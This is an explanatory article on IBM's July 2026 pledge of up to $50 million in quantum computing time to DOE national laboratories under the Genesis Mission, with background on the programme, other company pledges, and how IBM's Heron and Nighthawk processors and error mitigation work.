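# IBM's pledge of $50 million in quantum computer access to the US Genesis Mission

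## What did IBM promise in July 2026?

On 22 July 2026, IBM promised US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories up to $50 million worth of time on its quantum computers over five years. A quantum computer calculates with qubits, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them, and for certain problems it may need far fewer steps than any ordinary computer. The promise is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with artificial intelligence (AI). IBM is a member of the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies contribute to the programme.

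IBM made the promise in an IBM Research blog post, *IBM is committing up to $50 million worth of quantum compute access*. In the same post, it announced that DOE had selected an IBM-led research project for the mission. The project team will start from known quantum algorithms and use an AI agent to look for scientific problems that fit them. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as literature search.

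The two announcements are easy to confuse. IBM pledged machine time to the laboratories, whereas DOE is funding the IBM team's project. The project has a Phase I award, a short award to test whether an AI-based way of working deserves more money. According to The Quantum Insider's *DOE Announces $293 Million Genesis Mission Funding* (2026), such awards run for nine months and are worth $500,000 to $750,000. Even the largest would equal only 1.5% of the $50 million pledge. The headline of StorageReview's *IBM Genesis Mission Award Pairs $50M in Quantum Access* could lead a hurried reader to think that the government had awarded IBM $50 million, although the article describes the two separately.

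IBM's project is also not yet certain to go ahead. It was one of 278 that the Department of Energy (DOE) selected that day, 19 of them led by companies. DOE's announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), warns that selection begins a negotiation and does not commit DOE to any funding, and that DOE may withdraw a selection for any reason during the negotiation. IBM's post does not make either the access or the project conditional on the other.

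### The wording of the pledge

IBM promises to provide "up to the equivalent of $50 million" of access to "DoE national labs and their collaborators" over the next five years, on two types of processor, Heron and Nighthawk. It also promises technical support for connecting quantum machines to the laboratories' supercomputers and AI systems, and "collaboration on agreed-upon activities". Most of these phrases give IBM considerable discretion.

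IBM's pledge of "up to" $50 million sets a maximum but no minimum. IBM would have kept its promise even if the laboratories used only $8 million worth of time by 2031. It is also unclear whether a lower total would result from the laboratories asking for less or IBM offering less. Some of the coverage omitted "up to". Quantum Computing Report described "a $50 million commitment", which sounds like a fixed amount.

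"Equivalent" means that IBM is contributing services it values at $50 million, not money. The amount of computing this covers depends on the value IBM assigns to an hour of machine time. If that rate were doubled, $50 million would cover half as many hours. IBM could use its list price, the discounted price a large customer would actually pay, or its own cost of supplying the service, and it has not said which it is using. This is probably the most important gap in the pledge, because without a rate nobody can convert the sum into an amount of computing.

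The "collaborators" could be almost anyone who works with a DOE laboratory. IBM's text does not limit them to academic institutions, although Quantum Computing Report did. The laboratories work with many companies, and the 278 Genesis projects alone involve 157 companies and 142 universities. IBM is itself a collaborator. It said in November 2025 that it belonged to four of the five national quantum research centres that DOE funds, and its researchers recently simulated molten salts for fusion energy with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Cleveland Clinic. Read literally, the pledge would let such joint work draw on the $50 million, but it is unknown whether IBM intends this.

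Grammatically, the phrase "agreed-upon activities" applies to the collaboration and not to the machine time. A laboratory might therefore be free to run whatever it likes on the machines and need IBM's agreement only for joint work, or IBM might expect to approve both. The post supports either reading. It is also unclear about whether the $50 million includes technical support. IBM writes that the contribution "also features" this support, which suggests that it is additional, but IBM could be counting its engineers' hours toward the total.

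IBM named the Heron and Nighthawk processors in its pledge but has not said whether their successors count. That may matter over five years, because DOE wants a far more capable, error-corrected machine by late 2028 and IBM is building one of its own. If the laboratories' access stops at Heron and Nighthawk, they could spend the later part of the period on outdated hardware.

### What remains unpublished

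IBM's post neither includes nor links to a contract, and it gives no yearly schedule. Spread evenly, the pledge would come to $10 million a year, but IBM could provide little at first and most of it near the end. The post also does not specify who will divide the computer time among 17 laboratories, or by what rule.

It is also unclear how much of the access is new. DOE researchers could already use IBM's machines before the pledge. In January 2025 one of the department's computing centres, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, opened an "IBM Quantum Innovation Center" to give researchers access (Smith, 2025, *NERSC Offers Quantum Computing Access Via IBM Partnership*). IBM's post also mentions existing relationships with the Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos laboratories. The $50 million may add to those arrangements, or part of it may replace them as they come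 up for renewal, in which case the laboratories would have had that access anyway.

Three months after the pledge, the mission's public pages still did not fill these gaps. In late October 2026, the Department of Energy's library of Genesis documents held the list of project awards, a list of national challenges and several reports, but nothing on the terms of access to IBM's quantum computers. In mid-November, the department's resource page for award-winning teams had instructions for applying to use the mission's computing platform and AI models, but nothing about quantum time from IBM. IBM (2026) did not mention the $50 million when it announced a new research platform with Oak Ridge and the chipmaker AMD on 5 November, though this was an obvious occasion to report progress. A laboratory may still be handing out the time through its own user programme with little publicity.

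The published totals do not show IBM's share. On the day of the pledge, the Department of Energy (2026) put the commitments of all consortium members at more than $800 million and sorted them by kind, without giving a figure for any company. By November, the mission's director, Darío Gil, was citing a single figure of $2.5 billion in partner contributions, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

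The project is better documented than the access pledge. The Department of Energy (DOE) has published a model contract for the Genesis awards, *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*. Under it, DOE pays a team as it reaches agreed milestones and may end the agreement if the team misses one. If a team has to cover part of the cost, its contribution must be verifiable and may be in kind. Outsiders can therefore see roughly what an awardee owes DOE. No similar contract is public for the much larger access pledge, so outsiders can't tell what would happen if IBM delivered only a tenth of it.

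A private agreement may well exist, but until someone publishes one, the pledge is best treated as a statement of intent. IBM has a reputation to protect, so the pledge is worth something, though less than a contract. The mission's own language supports this reading. In *Genesis Mission*, May slides on the website of DOE's Idaho National Laboratory, Myshatyn (2026) wrote that consortium members "intend to contribute" computing power, AI tokens, expertise or support in kind.

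### Two errors in the coverage

IBM made the pledge in July. It wrote that DOE had announced its first projects "today", and DOE did so on 22 July. GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* lists the pledge among that day's announcements. The Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒 had reported it by 23 July, in *IBM 挹注 5000 萬美元量子運算 助美國 AI 科學發現計畫* (2026). Many people date the pledge to August because many reports appeared then, including the Russian-language *IBM выделит $50 млн на доступ к квантовым компьютерам* (2026), which the technology site ixbt.com published on 6 August.

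IBM had been involved in the Genesis Mission for seven months when it announced the $50 million pledge in July 2026, although the ixbt.com report also has it joining with that announcement. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, published on 18 December 2025, lists IBM among the organisations that had signed memorandums of understanding with DOE, along with Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nextgov/FCW's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* also named IBM as a participant at the time. To sign, an organisation needed only to have expressed interest or to have a relevant project under way with DOE.

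### The laboratories and their computers

DOE's 17 national laboratories, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Lawrence Berkeley in California and Los Alamos in New Mexico, are large public research institutions. Their research ranges from nuclear weapons to new materials, and several run supercomputers that outside scientists can apply to use.

A supercomputer has thousands of processors in one building, working on parts of the same problem at once. Physicists call it "classical", as they do a laptop, because its bits are always either 0 or 1. Many users share the machine, so a program called a scheduler decides when each job runs and records how long it takes. On 16 November 2026 IBM (2026) announced that it had worked with NVIDIA, the quantum computing company Pasqal and open-source developers to connect quantum processors to Slurm, one of the most widely used schedulers. A laboratory that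 adopts the new software can reserve and track quantum time much as it does ordinary processor time. That would let IBM and DOE measure the hours used, though not their dollar value.

### Qubits, circuits and shots

A bit in a laptop holds 0 or 1, but a qubit can hold a weighted combination of both. Measuring a qubit always gives 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the weights. IBM makes its qubits from superconducting circuits on a chip, while other companies use neutral atoms, ions or light (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

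Describing two qubits takes four weights, one for each possible result (00, 01, 10 and 11). Each additional qubit doubles the number of weights, so a full list for 120 qubits, the size of IBM's Nighthawk processor, would have about 10<sup>36</sup> entries, far more than any classical computer could store. Classical programs can often do without the full list, which is one reason it is hard to show that a quantum computer has outperformed them. Measuring the 120 qubits yields only 120 zeros and ones. A quantum algorithm must therefore make the weights of useless results cancel and those of useful results grow, so that the measurement is more likely to give a useful result.

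A gate is an operation that changes the weights. Some gates act on a single qubit. Two-qubit gates link two qubits and are the main source of errors in today's machines. A circuit is the full list of gates for one run, and a shot is one execution of the circuit, ending in a measurement.

A simple example is a circuit of two gates on two qubits, A and B, which both start at 0. The first gate puts A into an equal combination of 0 and 1. The second, a two-qubit gate, flips B only if A is 1. On a perfect machine, measuring both qubits then gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time. Each qubit's result is random, but the two always match, so 01 and 10 never occur.

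One shot returns just one pair of digits, which cannot show any of this, so the user runs the circuit 1,000 times and counts how often each pair appears. The figures below are invented, but a user might see similar ones.

| Result | Perfect machine | Noisy machine |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 508 | 481 |
| 11 | 492 | 469 |
| 01 | 0 | 27 |
| 10 | 0 | 23 |

The perfect machine's counts of 508 and 492 differ from 500 only by chance, as the counts of heads and tails would in 1,000 coin tosses. The 50 disagreements in the last column come from what physicists call noise. Qubits are extremely sensitive to changes in temperature and light (Ziady, 2026, *US awards IBM and other firms $2 billion*), and gates and measurements are slightly inaccurate. Fifty wrong results in 1,000 do little harm in a circuit with one two-qubit gate, but errors accumulate, and in a circuit with thousands of such gates they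 can hide the correct answer.

### Two ways of dealing with noise

Error mitigation leaves errors uncorrected while the machine runs, then estimates what the result would have been without them. In the example, the user might want the share of shots in which the qubits agree minus the share in which they disagree. The true value is 1, but the noisy machine gives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

The user can now deliberately increase the noise by applying the two-qubit gate three times in a row. The second application undoes the first, so the effect is the same as applying the gate once, but with about three times as much noise. If 135 of 1,000 shots now disagree, the result is 0.865 − 0.135 = 0.73. A straight line through the two values (0.90 at normal noise, 0.73 at triple noise) reaches 0.985 at zero noise, which is much closer to 1 even though the machine has not improved.

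This method took 2,000 shots instead of 1,000, and the extrapolation magnifies the chance variation in both counts, so a careful user would want even more. The number needed grows very steeply as circuits get longer. Mitigation also corrects only averages, so any single shot is as likely to be wrong as before. Users of the machines in IBM's pledge depend largely on methods of this kind, and the extra shots will use part of the time that IBM gives them.

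Error correction catches errors while the computation is running by spreading the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits. In the simplest scheme, three physical qubits stand for one logical qubit, with 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. The machine repeatedly checks whether neighbouring qubits match, without reading their values, because reading them would destroy the logical qubit's combination of 0 and 1. If the first and second differ while the second and third match, the first has probably flipped, and the system can allow for that. Real schemes must also catch a purely quantum kind of error that this scheme misses, so they need many more physical qubits for each logical one. They also need a fast classical computer to interpret the checks.

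If the physical qubits are good enough, adding more of them makes the logical qubit steadily more reliable. A fault-tolerant quantum computer is a machine in which this works well enough to run very long circuits. Researchers have demonstrated error correction in experiments, but IBM's first fault-tolerant machine, Starling, is still to come.

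## What is the Genesis Mission, and what have other companies pledged?

The Genesis Mission is mainly an AI programme, and quantum computers have a small part in it. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026). The order made the Secretary of Energy responsible for joining the national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data into one research system, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

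DOE's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) instead gives the goal as doubling the country's research and development output. A government could double output by spending twice as much, without raising productivity. DOE's goal requires scientists to get twice as much from each dollar or hour of work. Either goal needs an agreed measure of scientific output, and counts of papers, patents and new drugs would probably give different answers.

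### From an executive order to 297 projects

An executive order can assign tasks to agencies, but it cannot provide new money or legal authority, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*. DOE therefore began with money it already had, announcing $320 million in December 2025 for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories. Zhang (2025) reported that this included $30 million for a group led by Argonne National Laboratory to build scientific AI models.

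Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, argues that DOE was relabelling existing work. The December package included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme begun in 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment that has run since the 1980s. Lockwood believes that DOE also took the next round of Genesis money from its other offices' research budgets, but cites no document. If Lockwood is right, the headline totals overstate how much extra science the mission funds, although moving money towards AI can still change what scientists do.

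On 18 December DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations, including IBM. IBM, Google, Microsoft and Intel all develop quantum hardware, but none of the 24 was mainly a quantum computing company. DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium on 9 February 2026, according to the University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026). The consortium's work includes matching members for joint projects. According to *The Genesis Mission*, by the consultancy Everglade, members who contribute can get access in return to shared computing, data and facilities through agreements with DOE, the laboratories and other members. The consortium has four working groups, on AI models, data, computing infrastructure and robotics, but none specifically on quantum computing.

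In February, DOE published 26 scientific challenges, and in March it invited teams to compete for $293 million. Small teams could apply for nine-month awards, the type IBM's project later won, and large teams for three-year awards. Large teams had to include a private-sector partner, while DOE only encouraged small teams to find one, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. DOE received more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

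DOE named the first 278 projects at a summit in Washington on 22 July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. It is worth at least 80 times as much as IBM's award.

On the same day, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from over 15 agencies. The mission had begun at DOE but now covered subjects as far from energy as childhood cancer and space data. GovConWire gives figures for some of the money. The National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $380 million to automated laboratories and up to about $180 million to data. However, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reported that the president had asked Congress to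 cut NSF's budget by more than half. The Department of War expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, which had not yet begun. These sums make up about $2 billion of the $5 billion, and most of that $2 billion was still only planned.

The Department of Energy (DOE) announced the next awards on 8 October. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 large projects worth $159 million in total, an average of about $13 million each, and six small ones. It puts the first year's total at 297 projects, but the two rounds add up to 296, so DOE probably added one in between. If every small award is worth at least $500,000, all the awards together will cost at least $360 million, well above the $293 million on offer in March. DOE may be spreading the three-year awards over several annual budgets.

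Since autumn 2026, DOE has called AI "Super Intelligence (SI)", a name that The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* traces to Trump's rebranding efforts. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. DOE uses "SI" for the same kinds of tools it called AI in July, so readers can take "SI for science" in a Genesis document to mean "AI for science".

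### The shared platform

The teams are meant to work on a shared system, the American Science and Security Platform. Its main components are scientific data, AI models trained on that data, AI agents, and supercomputers to run all of this. Automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments, are also to be connected.

Suppose a team wants a better material for batteries. An AI model trained on decades of laboratory measurements proposes 10,000 candidates. An AI agent discards those that break basic chemical rules and sends the best 200 to a supercomputer, which simulates how each would behave. Robots then make the best ten and measure them. The model trains on the results and proposes better candidates in the next round. The White House calls this a "closed-loop" platform.

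Trump gave DOE 90 days to catalogue the available computers, 120 days to assemble the first data and models, and 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of the platform, according to PYMNTS. The last deadline fell on 21 August 2026. In July, DOE promised winning teams access to the platform, and by mid-November they could apply to use it. Some of the agent software is public. Fermilab, DOE's particle physics laboratory near Chicago, lists a release called "Genesis Agent Skills", a set of reusable instructions and tools for people who build such agents.

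### Lux, the first supercomputer for the mission

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is the first major computer that DOE has added for the mission. DOE and the chipmaker AMD invested in it jointly. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates it, Lux has more than 4,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. They are spread across more than 500 nodes, each in effect a computer with eight GPUs.

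Lux ranks 14th in the world on the Top500 list of supercomputers, with a speed of about 221 petaflops, or 221 million billion calculations a second. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) puts this at about a sixth of the speed of Frontier, Oak Ridge's older flagship. But the comparison understates how useful Lux is for AI, because the ranking uses high-precision arithmetic. Physical simulations often need that precision, while AI training can use much less precise numbers. At the lower precision, Lux's theoretical peak is more than 60 times as high.

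Lux opened to scientific users on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility had said that it would come online in October, and StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* reported in July that funded projects would start using it in October. The general opening was therefore at least two weeks late, a short delay for a machine of this size, though some teams may have run test jobs earlier. AMD named three kinds of Genesis work that have time on Lux: the design of fusion power plants, AI models for materials and manufacturing, and forecasts of river flow and water temperature in the Tennessee Valley.

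The terms of access to Lux are much clearer than those of IBM's pledge, which can't be converted into an amount of computing without a rate. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one node running for one hour). Half of these are for the Genesis Mission, equivalent to about 200 nodes, or 1,600 GPUs, running day and night. AMD can use the other half for its own testing or bring in paying partners, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six months.

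Three more machines, all classical computers, are due to follow. Department of Energy (2026) slides from March show two of them, Equinox and Solstice, which DOE is building with Oracle and NVIDIA. Oak Ridge expects the third, its next flagship, Discovery, in 2028.

### Where quantum computers fit in

The executive order lists quantum information science as one of six priority research fields, along with others such as biotechnology and nuclear energy. Its description of the platform's computing resources, which Lockwood quotes, covers laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud computing for AI but does not mention quantum computers. The mission was to study quantum computers, but it was not yet clear that it would use them.

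The Department of Energy (DOE) describes a larger role for quantum computing on the mission's website, where it says the platform will combine supercomputers, AI systems and "emerging quantum technologies" with scientific instruments. As part of a separate initiative called Quantum Genesis, DOE is also planning a national facility where scientists could use several types of quantum computer alongside its supercomputers.

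Most of the quantum work the mission has described so far uses AI to improve quantum computers. One of the national challenges the White House announced in July is to use AI to speed up quantum computing, sensing and communication, and to develop the first fault-tolerant quantum computer that is useful for science. One of the 12 large projects from October, led by Harvard University, works on error correction for scientific quantum computing. IBM's pledge is instead meant to give scientists quantum computers to use on their own problems. This makes it unusual within the mission, and DOE therefore has fewer established arrangements that it could fit into.

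Oak Ridge could in principle let one job use both Lux's GPUs and an IBM quantum computer, because Lux can use Slurm, the scheduler that IBM and its partners have connected to quantum processors. This is only a technical possibility so far.

### IBM's pledge beside the others

Companies announced their contributions in two main rounds, at the July summit and at a White House science summit on 8 October. Individual figures for July appear in Microsoft's *Powering America's Genesis Mission* (2026), Google's *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026), and Dawan Africa's *OpenAI commits $7 million to boost US scientific research through AI* (2026). MeriTalk lists all eleven pledges from October.

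| Date (2026) | Contributor | Amount | Contribution and period, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | All consortium members | Over $800 million | Computing, AI models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding |
| July | Microsoft | $60 million | $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years; $20 million in engineering help |
| July | IBM | Up to $50 million | Quantum computer time over five years |
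| July | Google | $40 million | AI tokens and cloud credits |
| July | OpenAI | $7 million | $4 million in access to its coding tool; $3 million in access to its models for two research campaigns |
| October | Eleven companies together | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits |
| October | NVIDIA | $1 billion | Part of the $2.4 billion |
| October | AMD | $500 million | Part of the $2.4 billion |
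| October | OpenAI | $200 million | Part of the $2.4 billion |
| October | Anthropic, Google | $150 million each | Part of the $2.4 billion |
| October | AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each | Part of the $2.4 billion |
| October | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $50 million | Up to $50 million in cloud credits over three years |
| October | Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each | Part of the $2.4 billion |

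IBM's $50 million is very likely in the July total, though neither DOE nor IBM has confirmed it. DOE was adding up commitments by consortium members, and IBM, a member, made its pledge on the same day. DOE also listed computing among the kinds of contribution. If DOE counted the full amount, IBM's pledge made up about 6% of the total. The average across the consortium's 41 outside organisations at the time was about $20 million.

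By October, IBM's $50 million pledge looked small, because it was a twentieth of NVIDIA's and only equal to the smallest of the eleven companies' pledges. IBM was not one of the eleven, but this does not suggest that it had withdrawn, since Microsoft was also missing and both had already pledged in July.

The July and October pledges add up to more than $3.2 billion, but this sum is not a reliable total. It is well above Gil's November figure of $2.5 billion for all partner contributions, most likely because some companies' October figures include what they had promised in July. Google's $150 million may include its earlier $40 million, for example. Gil may also have counted contributions differently.

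The October figures are as hard to interpret as IBM's. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the pledges are not cash, and that the White House did not say how long delivery would take, how agencies would share the credits or how anyone had calculated their value. OpenAI's pledge grew from $7 million to $200 million in eleven weeks. Such an increase is easier to make in credits than in cash, because credits may cost a company much less to supply than their stated value. The Straits Times reports that cloud companies already face heavy demand and can charge high prices, and that it is unclear how they will set capacity aside for scientists.

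AWS made the pledge most like IBM's. Both companies offer up to $50 million in computing, AWS over three years and IBM over five, so AWS's maximum averages about $17 million a year and IBM's $10 million. AWS has also explained that researchers submit proposals for the credits, which it applies to the winners' existing contracts. Microsoft has set up an office to handle requests from the laboratories. IBM has not published a comparable procedure.

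IBM's longer period helps laboratories that need time to learn how to use quantum computers, but it also exposes the pledge to more political change. The five years run to mid-2031, well after Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a later president could revoke the order that created the mission. Companies' standing can change much faster. Anthropic was one of the original 24 partners, but its name was missing from the mission's website in March 2026, after a dispute with the Department of Defense, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. At the time, DOE was reviewing all its uses of Anthropic's technology. Seven months later, Anthropic returned with a pledge of $150 million.

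Dollar totals are a poor guide to what each contribution could do for science. Some of the laboratories already use Google's AI. Kohli and Narain report that researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies used it to cut the time to calibrate a microscope from over 90 minutes to about 13. Thousands of scientists can use credits for tools like these straight away. IBM's is the only pledge in the table specifically for quantum computing, and GPU time is no direct substitute for it. But far fewer scientists have a problem that today's quantum computers can help with, so the $50 million of quantum time could be worth much more or much less to the mission than its 6% share of the July total suggests.

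## What can the quantum computers on offer do?

IBM's quantum computers can run circuits of several thousand two-qubit gates on more than 100 qubits, but almost every run of such a circuit has at least one error. Users have to compensate by repeating the circuit more times, so the length of circuit they can practically run depends much more on the gate error rate than on the number of qubits.

### Heron and Nighthawk

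The superconducting qubits in both processors behave like atoms. A qubit's two lowest energy levels stand for 0 and 1, and microwave pulses move it between them. The chips work only near absolute zero, and the newest cooling equipment that IBM (2026) has tested reaches temperatures within 0.015 degrees of it. A coupler between each pair of neighbouring qubits switches on their interaction for the duration of a two-qubit gate.

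The two processors differ mainly in layout. Heron's 156 qubits form what IBM's *Processor types* calls a heavy-hexagonal lattice, a honeycomb with an extra qubit in the middle of each side, so each qubit has at most three neighbours. Nighthawk has fewer qubits, 120, but more couplers, 218 against Heron's 176, according to IBM's *Our first Nighthawk QPU and latest Heron QPU are now available* (2026). A full grid of 10 rows and 12 columns would also have 218 couplers, and most of its qubits would have four neighbours.

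IBM opened the first version of Nighthawk (r1) to premium customers around the start of 2026 and has already replaced it with a much faster one (r2), released in September. IBM publishes measurements for each of its machines. The table gives those from late October 2026 for the best Heron on the list, a working Nighthawk r1 and the only Nighthawk r2.

| | Heron (ibm_boston) | Nighthawk r1 (ibm_berlin) | Nighthawk r2 (ibm_phoenix) |
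|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits that users can program | 156 | 120 | 120 |
| Two-qubit error, best pair | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.08% |
| Two-qubit error, chain of 100 qubits | 0.27% | 0.47% | 0.27% |
| Readout error, median qubit | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Maximum circuits per second | 3,800 | 250 | 109,700 |

IBM also lists 458 "physical qubits" for Nighthawk r2. This total includes 218 couplers and 120 components that reset the qubits. These extra parts are physically similar to qubits but can't hold a user's data.

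The two rows of two-qubit errors differ because gates disturb one another. The best-pair figure comes from the most accurate link on the chip. For the other figure, IBM runs gates along a chain of 100 qubits and averages the error, as *View backend details* explains. That average is closer to the error in a large circuit, but it is still lower than typical because IBM measures six promising chains and reports the best.

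These figures also change over time. IBM earlier listed the same Heron machine with a chain error of 0.19% and a median error of 0.12% for pairs tested in isolation. One error per 1,000 gates is therefore a fair approximation for a typical pair when the machine is performing well, but it is too optimistic for a circuit that uses the whole chip.

### Why more connections make circuits shorter

A two-qubit gate works only on neighbouring qubits. To link two qubits that are further apart, the machine must first bring their contents next to each other by swapping the contents of adjacent qubits. Each swap normally takes three two-qubit gates, so linking two qubits with one other between them takes four gates instead of one.

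Suppose an algorithm has 1,000 two-qubit gates, and on a given chip half of them link qubits that have one other qubit between them. The 500 direct gates stay as they are, but the other 500 now require 2,000 gates, so the circuit grows to 2,500 gates to do the same computation. Good software can avoid some of these swaps by choosing where to place the data. Nighthawk's additional connections can also reduce this overhead, according to The Quantum Insider's *IBM’s Nighthawk r2 Quantum Processor Targets a 25-Fold Increase in Circuit Speed*.

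How much they help depends on the problem. A physicist simulating a magnet whose atoms form a square grid can assign each atom its own qubit on Nighthawk and needs no swaps. The same simulation would need many swaps on Heron, because its smallest closed loop has 12 qubits, compared with four on Nighthawk. A problem that matches Heron's honeycomb layout would gain nothing from Nighthawk's grid and could use Heron's 36 additional qubits.

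### What "5,000+ QuOps" and "100,000 circuits per second" mean

In its pledge, IBM described the latest Nighthawk systems as capable of "5,000+ QuOps" and up to 100,000 circuits per second. QuOps is short for qubit operations. IBM's *How to measure the performance of a quantum computer* defines it as the number of two-qubit operations that a machine can reliably execute before errors overwhelm the computation. It limits the size of a single circuit, regardless of how fast the circuit runs. Some coverage reported the QuOps figure as a speed, an easy mistake because the term resembles FLOPS, a common unit of computer speed.

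In each time step of the magnet simulation, every qubit has to interact once with each of its neighbours, which takes 218 gates on Nighthawk. A limit of 5,000 gates therefore allows about 23 steps, enough to follow the magnet for a short while. Many other algorithms, however, need millions of gates or more.

IBM's definition sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". A user who needs an average to within 10% can run a longer circuit than one who needs it to within 1%, and both could call their results reliable. A QuOps figure is therefore less exact than a qubit count, and another manufacturer's figure may rest on a different standard.

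In November, IBM described Nighthawk as running up to 7,500 two-qubit operations at up to 100,000 samples per second. This is compatible with the July wording. The "5,000+" figure allowed for the rise to 7,500, which reflects a result on Nighthawk r2 that IBM reported when it released that version. The speed is unchanged, because each run of a circuit returns one sample, so 100,000 circuits, samples or shots per second are the same thing.

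Most of the speed comes from less waiting between runs. Before each run, every qubit has to return to 0. Heron measures its qubits and flips those that are at 1, but this leaves some errors, so the machine also sits idle for hundreds of microseconds while the qubits settle. Nighthawk r2 can instead connect each qubit briefly to a cold part of the chip that drains its energy. This cuts the idle time to as little as one microsecond and makes wrong starting values about 25 times rarer.

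Quantum Computing Report pointed out that the full 100,000 is available only for short circuits. Speeds for long circuits can be estimated from IBM's own list, which also gives the number of layers (sets of gates that run at the same time) that each machine can execute per second in a test circuit 100 qubits wide and 100 layers deep. Nighthawk r2 executes 2 million layers per second, or about 20,000 complete circuits, compared with about 3,400 circuits per second for the best Heron. Such a circuit has room for up to 5,000 two-qubit gates, so for circuits near the QuOps limit, Nighthawk r2 is probably about six times as fast as Heron, not 25 times. Customers' own workloads vary, and in its November announcement of the next Nighthawk, IBM (2026) cited speedups of 8 to 19 times over earlier processors.

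Nighthawk's speed depends on the version. Nighthawk r1 runs 250 circuits per second, far fewer than Heron. The July figure fits only r2, which IBM had not yet released at the time. When IBM took the October measurements, 2,866 jobs were waiting for its one listed r2 machine. A laboratory given time on r1 instead would need more than a day to run a batch of short circuits that r2 could finish in five minutes.

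### How often a long circuit runs without error

If each two-qubit gate fails once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, the probability that all the gates in a 5,000-gate circuit work is 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 0.7%. For 7,500 gates, it is about 0.06%, or one run in 1,800. At the 0.27% error rate that IBM measured across 100 qubits, a 5,000-gate circuit would run without a gate failure about once in a million times.

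Reading out the answer also adds errors. With an error rate of 0.7% per qubit, the machine would read all 120 qubits correctly only 43% of the time. This matters less than it seems because readout happens once, at the end, so a longer circuit doesn't add readout errors.

By ordinary standards, a machine with 5,000 QuOps nearly always fails at a 5,000-gate circuit. IBM can still call the circuit usable because error mitigation recovers averages even when most runs are faulty.

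### What error mitigation costs

The same arithmetic gives the number of extra shots that mitigation needs. If each gate has a chance p of an error, the chance that a run of G gates is clean is (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. For small p, this is very close to e<sup>−pG</sup>, where e is about 2.718. If we assume, for simplicity, that any error scrambles a run completely, so that the faulty runs average to zero, then only the clean runs contribute, and the measured average is the true one multiplied by e<sup>−pG</sup>. With 5,000 gates and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per gate, a true value of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.005.

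A user who knows the error rate can multiply the result by e<sup>pG</sup>, here about 150, to restore it. But an average over N shots also varies by chance, typically by about 1/√N, and the multiplication magnifies that variation just as much. The final uncertainty is therefore about e<sup>pG</sup>/√N. To keep it down to some chosen value ε, the user needs

N = e<sup>2pG</sup> / ε<sup>2</sup>

shots. A perfect machine would need only 1/ε<sup>2</sup>, so noise multiplies the cost by e<sup>2pG</sup>. This grows exponentially with the product of gates and error rate. The next table applies the formula to an error of 1 in 1,000 and an uncertainty of about 0.03, for which a perfect machine needs 1,000 shots. The times assume 20,000 shots per second, which is somewhat generous for the longest circuits.

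| Two-qubit gates | Runs without error | Shots needed | Time on Nighthawk r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 7,400 | Under a second |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 22 million | 18 minutes |
| 7,500 | 0.06% | 3.3 billion | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 490 billion | 9 months |

For users with long circuits, a modest improvement in gate quality would help more than IBM's large improvement in speed. At this error rate, a machine that is 25 times as fast can handle only about 1,600 more gates in the same time, whereas cutting the error rate by 30% would extend a 5,000-gate circuit to about 7,100 gates with no extra shots. Speed is still very valuable to users who run many short circuits.

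At the error rate of 0.27%, the formula gives roughly a thousand years for 5,000 gates. IBM nevertheless reported accurate results from circuits of 7,500 gates, so the simplification must be too pessimistic for at least some circuits. The main reason is probably that many errors don't affect the result. If the user wants the average of one qubit, an error on the far side of the chip near the end of the circuit can't spread to that qubit in time, and some other errors leave the measured quantity unchanged. If only 2,000 of the 5,000 gates can affect the answer, the estimate falls to about 40 minutes.

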